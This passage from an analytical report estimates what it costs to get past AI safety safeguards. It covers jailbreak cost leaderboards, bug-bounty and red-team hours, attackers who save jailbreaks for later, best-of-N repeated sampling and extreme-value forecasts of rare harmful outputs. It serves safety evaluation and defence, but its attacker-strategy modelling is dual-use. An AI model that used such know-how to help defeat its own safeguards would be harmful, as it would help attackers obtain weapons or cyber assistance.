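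Expertise made a large difference. Of the expert's candidates, 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. Someone with the same experience would need to try one or two candidates on average against Grok and about two against Gemini. The expert and the random search did well in the same domains, which suggests that they mostly exploited the same weaknesses. The 500 candidates were not tailored to any one model, so an expert who concentrated on Gemini could probably have done better.

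The $58 figure for Grok is an average over 63 jailbreaks, many of which worked in only one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by presenting $58 as enough to develop an attack that gets harmful information out of Grok in every domain. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok. Expert candidates found none there either, though they had found ten against the previous version, Grok 4.3.

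### What a single jailbreak costs

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, so an average over 63 jailbreaks is an odd measure of his costs. Timm and colleagues also estimate what he would spend if he tried candidates in random order and stopped at the first universal one. He screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four work. He tests the rest on up to 103 requests and accepts one that succeeds on at least 75%. By a standard sample-size calculation, about 103 requests are enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a good one.

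His expected cost is

cost of one jailbreak = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplicate factor

The price per attempt depends on the length of the exchange and on what the developer charges. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and that, of 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, 100 pass the screen and ten of those turn out to be universal. Every candidate gets 8 attempts in the screen, and the one in ten that pass get another 95, so the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. The attacker has to test about 100 candidates to find a universal jailbreak, which takes 1,750 attempts and costs $87.50. The real calculation replaces the ten with the sum of the candidates' estimated probabilities of passing both tests.

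The duplicate factor allows for jailbreaks that are versions of one idea. The similarity of two candidates is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks they use between them, leaving out any block common to all candidates. It ranges from 0 to 1. For jailbreaks that are equally likely to pass, the effective number of distinct ones is

effective number = (number of jailbreaks)² ÷ (sum of the similarities of all ordered pairs, including each jailbreak with itself)

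If the ten jailbreaks have nothing in common, the effective number is 100 ÷ 10 = 10. If every pair has a similarity of one third, the effective number is 100 ÷ (10 + 90 × ⅓) = 2.5. The duplicate factor is then 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4, which raises the cost from $87.50 to $350.

This correction is open to question. Timm and colleagues argue that a cluster of similar jailbreaks is harder to find than the same number of scattered ones. But an attacker who draws at random from a fixed list of 1,000 candidates, ten of which work, needs the same number of draws on average whether or not the ten are similar. Similarity matters more after the developer responds, because one change to a classifier may block all ten similar jailbreaks. Without the correction, the estimated cost of finding a first jailbreak would be even lower for the two weaker models.

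With the correction, the estimates for the random search are as follows.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

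The choice of estimate can change which domain looks weakest. The announcement calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where the search found any jailbreaks for Grok. The two estimates can differ because they assume different ways of searching, and only the one in the table corrects for duplicates. For an evaluator estimating what the extortion gang in the ferry case would pay, $206 is the better starting point.

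The cost also depends on the attacker's method. If he skipped the screen and ran the long test on every candidate, the cyber figures would rise to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen and their other assumptions, the dollar amounts changed by up to about tenfold, but Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, and the other two remained far more expensive. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than any single price.

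### What zero successes prove

The entries marked ">$14,200" are *censored* estimates, meaning that the true cost is higher than the test could measure. Similarly, a study of light bulbs that ends after 1,000 hours can't show how long the bulbs still burning would have lasted. Dividing by zero successes would give an infinite cost, which is unjustified because a failed search doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists.

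When no attempt succeeds, statisticians use the *rule of three* to put an upper limit on the success rate. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So after *n* failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

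Timm and colleagues calculate the price as if the candidates' probabilities of passing added up to 3. With 1,000 candidates, the attacker would then have to test about 333 of them on average. The cost of testing that many is the lower limit on the price.

The limit is weaker than it sounds. At a rate of 0.3%, as many as 300,000 of the more than 100 million combinations could work, and the random search would still be unlikely to find one. Timm and colleagues describe $14,200 as the least an attacker will have to spend, but the rule only sets a lower limit on the average cost. If 0.3% of candidates work, an attacker has about a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, at less than a third of the average cost. Among many attackers, some will find one early, and they can share it.

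Strangely, the limit is also $14,200 for all four models, whether or not the attacker uses a screen. The formula includes each model's price and the number of attempts per candidate, which should differ between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and should be far higher for an attacker who doesn't screen. The figure looks like one common ceiling, and it can't show which of those two models is harder to jailbreak.

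A person chose the 500 expert candidates, so they aren't a random sample and the rule of three doesn't give a limit for other combinations. But the same candidates produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks against Grok and Gemini, so their failure to produce any against the other two models is informative. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Timm and colleagues had tested two weeks earlier, also withstood both sets.

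### Grading errors

Three automatic graders scored each response for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content from a prepared list, and a response counted as a success only if it satisfied all three. To check the graders, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. The graders had marked 2.3% of harmless responses as successes. After a second, blind review of the disagreements, their miss rate was 24.7% for Gemini (21 of 85 true jailbreaks) and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. They missed a third of the true jailbreaks in biology.

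A miss rate of this size can substantially lower the count of universal jailbreaks. If the graders missed a quarter of successes evenly, a candidate that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 68% and fail the final test. To reach 75%, it would have to work on nearly every request. The misses are probably uneven, since a strong jailbreak may produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise, and 18 candidates did pass against Gemini. Still, the true number is probably higher than 18, and the true cost lower than $278.

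The graders' miss rate is unknown for the two strongest models. The hand-labelled sample came from earlier versions, with 100 random responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Labellers first counted five GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks, but a second review reversed all five, which left no successful jailbreaks in the sample that the graders could have missed. By the rule of three, up to 3% of such responses from either model could still have been successful jailbreaks.

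### Adaptive attacks and other costs

Timm and colleagues left out *adaptive* attacks, which adjust to the target's responses, because running them for so many combinations would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The random search doesn't show whether an adaptive attacker might spend more than $14,200 or much less. A determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to notes on an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* This suggests that jailbreaks for them exist and that skilled labour is the main expense.

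The dollar figures cover only what the developer charges for queries, not labour. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and Timm and colleagues caution that for anyone else the figures measure relative difficulty and shouldn't be read as a price. Building the toolkit takes time and skill. So does recognising a good answer without the lists of expected content that FAR.AI's graders used, which a novice wouldn't have. The $206 figure is therefore probably too low for the novice in the ferry case. It could be too high for an attacker who wants help with only one task, because he doesn't need a jailbreak that works on three quarters of all requests in a domain.

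Account bans would also add to the cost, since a search like this sends a developer thousands of suspicious queries. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave considers bans weak for now because resellers make new accounts cheap. He suggests a minimum deposit, which an attacker would lose with every ban. If the deposit were $100 and an attacker lost five accounts during the search, the cost would rise by $500, several times the price of jailbreaking Grok in most domains.

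Companies have replaced several of the tested models since July, so the prices are out of date. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models but reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, rather than the cost of a jailbreak. In November 2026, this chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. By the formula for cost per success, a break would cost about 71 times the price of an attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 times for Gemini 4 Neon. These breaks aren't universal jailbreaks, so their costs wouldn't be comparable with $307 or $14,200.

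An attacker can also use a different model. FAR.AI has not yet ranked models with public weights, but Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. An attacker has to pay only the lowest evasion cost among the models good enough for his purpose. In the formula for an attempt's chance of success, a capable and poorly protected rival raises *b*, what the attacker could do without the model under assessment. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 then prevent less harm than one would estimate from its figures alone, because some of the attackers they stop will switch to the rival.

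## Measuring effort in hours of human work

FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out labour. To measure it, a developer gives people a protected model, a list of forbidden questions and a reason to keep trying, then counts the hours they spend. The count depends heavily on who they are, what they know about the system, how much they can earn and what the developer accepts as a success.

### Anthropic's bounty programme

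*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested new classifiers meant to stop people getting help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, which runs *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The group ranged from university professors and professional red teamers to motivated newcomers.

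Every participant got the same ten forbidden questions and a description of how the system worked, and had to find one method that would get answers to all ten. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got answered, and $95,000 in total. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as a helpful-only model's typical answer on a list of expected details. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more, whereas a novice with bad intentions would not get this feedback.

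Usage logs show when people sent messages but not how long they spent thinking in between. Sharma and colleagues therefore divided the logs into slots of fixed length, counted every slot in which a person used the system, and calibrated the total against participants' own estimates from a survey. They estimated a total of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. The true figure may be lower, because participants may have overstated their hours even though their pay didn't depend on what they reported.

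None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered at least seven, or about one such report for every 520 hours of work. But Sharma and colleagues believe that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points without being much use. When they required answers as detailed as the helpful-only model's, no report answered more than five questions.

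The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so these hours apply to a version too strict to sell. One report also seemed to contain answers to every question, because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, because the classifiers had worked. That makes sense in a test of classifiers, but an estimate of the effort needed to evade safeguards should include such errors, since an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

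### The public demonstration and later tests

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats. They had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

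Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

The difference between one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and none in 4,720 could easily be chance. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, they have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720. The demonstration was also easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

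*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty tests of four later versions, with top payments of $25,000 to $35,000. Its main measure is serious finds per query. A find is serious if it yields answers to at least six of eight questions, with half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Queries | Serious finds | Finds per million queries | Finds that answered all eight |
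|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the production version had been no better than the previous generation, participants would have made 3.7 serious finds on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of making one or none.

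The zero for the two-stage version covers only the bounty programme. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, and some attackers will be more capable than those participants.

### How long specialists take

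The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must produce answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the specialists have found one for every system they have tested. They needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model, using a weakness that was already public. Another leading model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new method. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

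Each time comes from a single search, so luck matters a great deal. If discoveries come at random at a steady rate, one search of seven hours is consistent with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The increase is harder to explain by luck, because search times for two equally difficult models would differ at least 40-fold in fewer than one comparison in 20.

Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, describes time as a "pretty rough metric". In *State of Jailbreaks*, he reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes improvements in jailbreak resistance mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

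In 2026, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. That is close to the longest biology times of 2025, so some developers may now protect against cyber misuse about as well as against biological misuse, though the comparison is between different models. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute could not verify how well the final version held up.

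Hours of expert time also leave out the tools experts use. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the Institute's team broke one system with its own program, which sent thousands of automated prompts. Developers also automate their searches, on a much larger scale. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time searching for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million. A test that reports only human hours will understate the effort if a machine made most of the attempts, so evaluators need to report both human hours and machine effort.

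### Why the average misleads

Participants in public contests vary widely in skill. Gray Swan, which runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, held a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models. They broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or with 2.8% of messages. Among the 24 ranked models, the rate ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

That averages 35 breaks per person, but only 1,179 people, about 26%, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. These breaks were much smaller achievements than a universal jailbreak. The percentages are also hard to compare with other studies because Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, even when one attack takes several. Gray Swan sells safety testing, so it has a commercial interest in how seriously people take such results.

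When skills are this uneven, the average time people need to succeed is a poor predictor of when the first person will succeed. Suppose 100 people start looking for a universal jailbreak at the same time. Ninety-nine would each need 10,000 hours on average, and one expert would need 30. The group average is about 9,900 hours. But if each person's chance of success stays constant from hour to hour, the first jailbreak will come after about 23 hours on average, probably from the expert.

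Once the expert posts the jailbreak, the other 99 can copy it in minutes. The extortion gang in the ferry case was willing to spend two working days on the safeguards, and the novice three hours. Neither would search for 30 hours, so the safeguards would seem to stop both if we measured effort by the average time, or even by the expert's time. But with the jailbreak online, both can get past the safeguards. The time they need depends on how quickly the fastest finder succeeds and whether that person shares the result.

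"Hours to a jailbreak" can mean the time spent by the person who succeeded or the total spent by everyone who tried, and the two can be very far apart. In Anthropic's test of its production version, the one person who made a serious find reported 30 hours of work, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736. A forecast for a similarly skilled attacker should fall between these figures, because the 30 hours leave out people who were just as good but had less luck, and the 1,736 hours include the time of people who had little chance of finding anything.

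### From a red team to a million users

A released model also faces many more people than a red team can employ. Suppose a red team spends 3,000 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a rate of up to one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If a million users then try for one minute each, they spend about 16,700 hours in total and would find about 17 at that rate.

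Even if the rate were much lower, at one find per 10,000 hours, the million users together would still have an 81% chance of at least one find, and the red team would have had a 74% chance of finding nothing.

This calculation wrongly treats all hours as equal. The finds in Anthropic's tests typically took tens of hours, and people who each try for a minute can't combine their minutes into one sustained effort. Casual users are therefore unlikely to come near the upper limit of 17 finds. But 500 determined people working 30 hours each would supply 15,000 hours, almost as many as the million casual users, and could make up to 15 finds at the same rate.

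Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its staff, governments and outside organisations had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic still considered it likely that someone would eventually find one. It also described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so a million curious users would be less than 1% of them.

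### What changes after release

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the report led the US government to restrict access to the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). However, the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

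Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Measures like these may not make a jailbreak any harder to find, but they shorten the time for which it works. A rough way to combine the two is

average number of working jailbreaks = finds per month × months each one keeps working

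Suppose, with made-up figures, that people find two universal jailbreaks a month and the developer blocks each one after six days, or a fifth of a month. On average, 0.4 jailbreaks work at any time, and if people find them at random times, an attacker has a 33% chance of there being at least one that works on a given day. If the developer takes a month to block each one, the average rises to two and the chance to 86%, even though finding a jailbreak takes the same number of hours.

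Publishing a jailbreak makes it available to more attackers but also alerts the developer, so it may not work for long. Public claims can also be wrong. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher shared examples of a supposed Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but an evaluator who counted every public claim as a working jailbreak would overestimate how often jailbreaks are found.

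### Jailbreaks that attackers save for later

The jailbreaks that last longest are probably those the developer never hears about. An attacker who has one must decide when to use it, since using it may expose it. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model of this choice. Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let *τ* be the number of months in which the capabilities of AI models double. The model assumes that a working jailbreak is worth 1 unit today, 2 units after one doubling, 3 after two, and so on. The expected value of waiting *t* months is then

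value of waiting = 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it's worth if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

best delay = h ÷ ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

The post takes a doubling time of 4.3 months from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. If the half-life is six months, the attacker should wait a little over four months and can expect 22% more value than from using the jailbreak immediately. If it is a year, the attacker should wait 13 months and can expect about 90% more, even though there is a slightly more than even chance that the jailbreak will have stopped working by then.

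If attackers behave this way, developers observe less misuse than is already possible. Low misuse after a release could mean that the safeguards work, or that the people who can get past them are waiting for a better model. Skilled groups may also not have started looking for ways past the safeguards, because models have been too weak to be worth their time. In either of the last two cases, attacks could increase suddenly when a more capable model appears, even if its safeguards are as good as before.

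How many attackers save jailbreaks is unknown, and the model probably exaggerates the incentive for most of them. It ignores any preference for money now over money later, such as that of an extortion gang with bills to pay. It also assumes that a jailbreak will carry over to later AI models with the same half-life, although a developer may replace its classifiers when it releases a new one. The post mentions an estimate that secret flaws in ordinary software last a median of about five years, but a company can change an AI model on its own servers much faster than millions of users update their programs. Waiting makes most sense for a patient and well-funded group, such as the intelligence service in the ferry case.

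Bounties discourage hoarding by giving the finder an immediate buyer. Anthropic's top payment of $35,000 might well persuade an independent researcher to report a universal jailbreak. A group that expects to earn millions from the jailbreak, or wants it for espionage, would have little reason to sell.

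## What repeated attempts do to the probability

An attacker without a universal jailbreak may still get the one answer they need by asking enough times. Model output is partly random, so a model can refuse an input a thousand times and then give a harmful answer on the next try. The chance that a single try produces a harmful answer is the input's elicitation probability, *p*. A tester can estimate *p* by sending the input many times and calculating the share of answers that are harmful.

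The chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each try has a probability *p* of one in a million of producing a harmful answer, and attackers make a million tries. The chance that all of them fail is about 37%, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%, even though the expected number is 1. For a 95% chance of at least one, the attackers would need about 3/*p* tries, or three million.

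In the ferry case, the novice and the gang face the same model with the same safeguards. Suppose an input has a *p* of 0.1%. The novice, who types it three times by hand, has a 0.3% chance of getting the answer. The gang, which uses a program to send it 10,000 times, is almost certain to get the answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repeated attempts on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most predictable answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

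### Why the average success rate misleads

Some requests are much harder to break than others, and an average success rate per try doesn't show this. The average is 1% if every request has a *p* of 1%, and also if 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. But 100 tries at each request will break 63% of them in the first case and only 1% in the second. The share of requests broken after *n* tries is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all requests. The table gives this share for these two cases and for two made-up ones in between.

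| How *p* varies between requests | Broken after 1 try | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has *p* = 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Moderate variation | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| Strong variation | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% always succeed, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Putting the average of 1% straight into the formula overestimates the risk in every row except the top one. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that did worse on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

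Estimating *p* separately for each request causes the opposite error if the test is short. A request that fails 100 times in a row gets an estimate of zero, although its true *p* could be as high as 3%. When Feng and colleagues used this method to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries from the results of 100, the predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average and were nearly always too low.

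Researchers first tried to extrapolate the curve itself. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report that two groups found the same pattern in 2024, one studying ordinary tasks and the other "best-of-N" jailbreaking, where an attacker tries many times and needs to succeed only once. In both, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of tries. This was puzzling because the chance of continued failure on any single request falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the slower decline to differences between requests. The easy ones break early, and progress slows because the remaining ones are harder. If enough requests have a chance of success per try (*p*) very close to zero, the average follows a power law.

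*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting a straight line to the early part of such a curve predicts the rest poorly. The points all reuse the same tries, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. A short test may also end before the curve reaches its long-run slope. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how *p* varies across requests and calculate the curve from that. They also use more of their tries on the requests that have failed so far, since these determine the later part of the curve.

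### The Beta model and Budget@τ

Feng and colleagues work out this approach in full. They assume that *p* varies between requests according to a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its height at *p* is

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) ÷ B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small α means that many requests have a *p* near zero.

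A request survives *N* tries with probability (1 − *p*)^N. To find the share of all requests that survive, multiply this by the height of the curve and add up over every value of *p*. The extra factor only raises the exponent of (1 − *p*) by *N*, so the result is another Beta curve's constant divided by the original one:

share unbroken after N tries = B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β)

When *N* is much larger than β, this is close to a power law:

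success rate after N tries ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

Here C = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each tenfold increase in tries divides the share of requests still unbroken by 10^α, so 10% of them remain unbroken if α is 1, and 79% if α is 0.1. The two middle rows of the table above are Beta distributions with these values of α, and with β set to keep the average at 1%.

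To fit the model, a tester makes *n* tries at each request and finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. This allows for the chance that a request with no successes was merely unlucky. The most accurate version of the forecast then starts from the unbroken share that the tester measured:

share unbroken after N tries ≈ share unbroken after n tries × (n ÷ N)^α

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.5, about 13% will be unbroken after 1,000.

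The same equation can be solved for the number of tries. *Budget@τ* is the number needed to reach a target success rate τ:

Budget@τ ≈ n × (share unbroken after n tries ÷ (1 − τ))^(1/α)

In the example, reaching 95% takes 100 × (40% ÷ 5%)² = 6,400 tries per request. If α were 0.25, it would take about 410,000. The attacker therefore needs more tries when α is smaller, although Feng and colleagues state the reverse at one point.

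They tested the model's predictions on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attacks, two target models and two automatic judges. For each combination they made 10,000 tries per request to establish the true rates, then gave the model only 100 of those tries. Its predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the largest error was about 6 points. In three cases they also predicted Budget@95% from 200 tries. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197, compared with true values of 484, 320 and 223.

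These are good results. Even with only 50 tries per request, the average error at 1,000 tries was 2.3 points. But these forecasts covered only a tenfold or twentyfold increase in tries, and the Budget@95% cases needed at most two and a half times as many tries as the test. Longer forecasts depend heavily on α, which ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 in the experiments. In the example with 40% unbroken, a tester who estimated α as 0.20 when it was 0.15 would underestimate Budget@95% by a factor of 32.

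The Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is repeated enough. If a classifier blocks some requests every time, the success rate levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues extend the distribution to include a share of requests that never succeed, but a short test can't measure that share well, because a request that has failed 1,000 times might never succeed or might have a *p* of 0.2%.

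In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) checked the forecasts over a longer range, up to 10,000 tries at each of 400 requests on two small open models. The power law's exponent kept growing with the number of tries. Biroli's own model, in which the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve across requests, predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one target model and 2 on the other. A growing exponent means that requests break faster than the Beta model predicts, which may help explain why nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve forecasts were too low.

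Biroli also found that a small set of requests can distort the end of the curve. Once repeated tries have broken all but the hardest request, the curve describes only that one, and the unbroken share falls exponentially. A tester might wrongly conclude that the model's resistance had suddenly collapsed, when the set just contained no harder requests.

### Forecasting the worst inputs after release

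The Beta model covers many tries at a fixed list of requests. After release, an AI model receives a vast number of different inputs, most of them once, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest *p*. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how high *p* will be for those few.

Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one input in *n* reaches. A tester with 1,000 inputs can estimate Q(100) directly but not Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues convert each input's *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the highest scores, they expect a straight-line relation:

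ln(share of inputs scoring above ψ) ≈ a × ψ + b

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score that one input in *n* reaches, and reversing the conversion gives its probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Under this relation, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs divides −ln *p* for the worst input by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has a *p* of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻², or 1%, for 10,000 inputs and 10% for 100,000. Evaluators can therefore use a test in which nothing went wrong to forecast that a larger set of inputs will include one that works 10% of the time.

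Jones and colleagues base the straight line on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, these maxima follow one of three families of distributions, one of which, the Gumbel, produces this line. To fit the line, they rank the test inputs by score, take the ten highest, and regress the logarithm of the share on the score using least squares. They then extend the line to the number of inputs expected after release.

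From the extended line they forecast the *p* of the worst input, the share of inputs with a *p* above some threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each input gets one try. This last forecast uses the repeated-attempt formula with a different *p* for each try:

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 inputs about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested on 100 to 1,000 inputs and forecast the results for up to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful answer. They made these forecasts by fitting a line to the top ten scores and, for comparison, by fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

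| Forecast | Average error of the line, in orders of magnitude | Average error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| *p* of the worst input | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst input were within one order of magnitude. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they mostly erred on the side of caution.

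Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be calculated without sampling but excludes every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a key term in them. The forecast error for the worst input fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, though these forecasts spanned at most two orders of magnitude. The forecast predicted three out of four cases in which the worst input's *p* was below 50% in the test and above it afterwards.

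A service that handles a billion queries a day receives a million times as many as a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think their method could extrapolate that far, but it assumes that inputs after release resemble those in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models.

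Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to several causes. Chance affects which inputs make the top ten, which tends to raise the forecast. The true relation may also be curved, which can raise or lower it. The most worrying possibility is that the test contains no examples of a rare kind of input, because the forecast will then be too low. In their example, a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million inputs would probably not appear in a test of a million, but would appear about a hundred times in ten billion inputs after release. A new jailbreak is a missing input of this kind, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from old inputs.

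### Measuring very small probabilities

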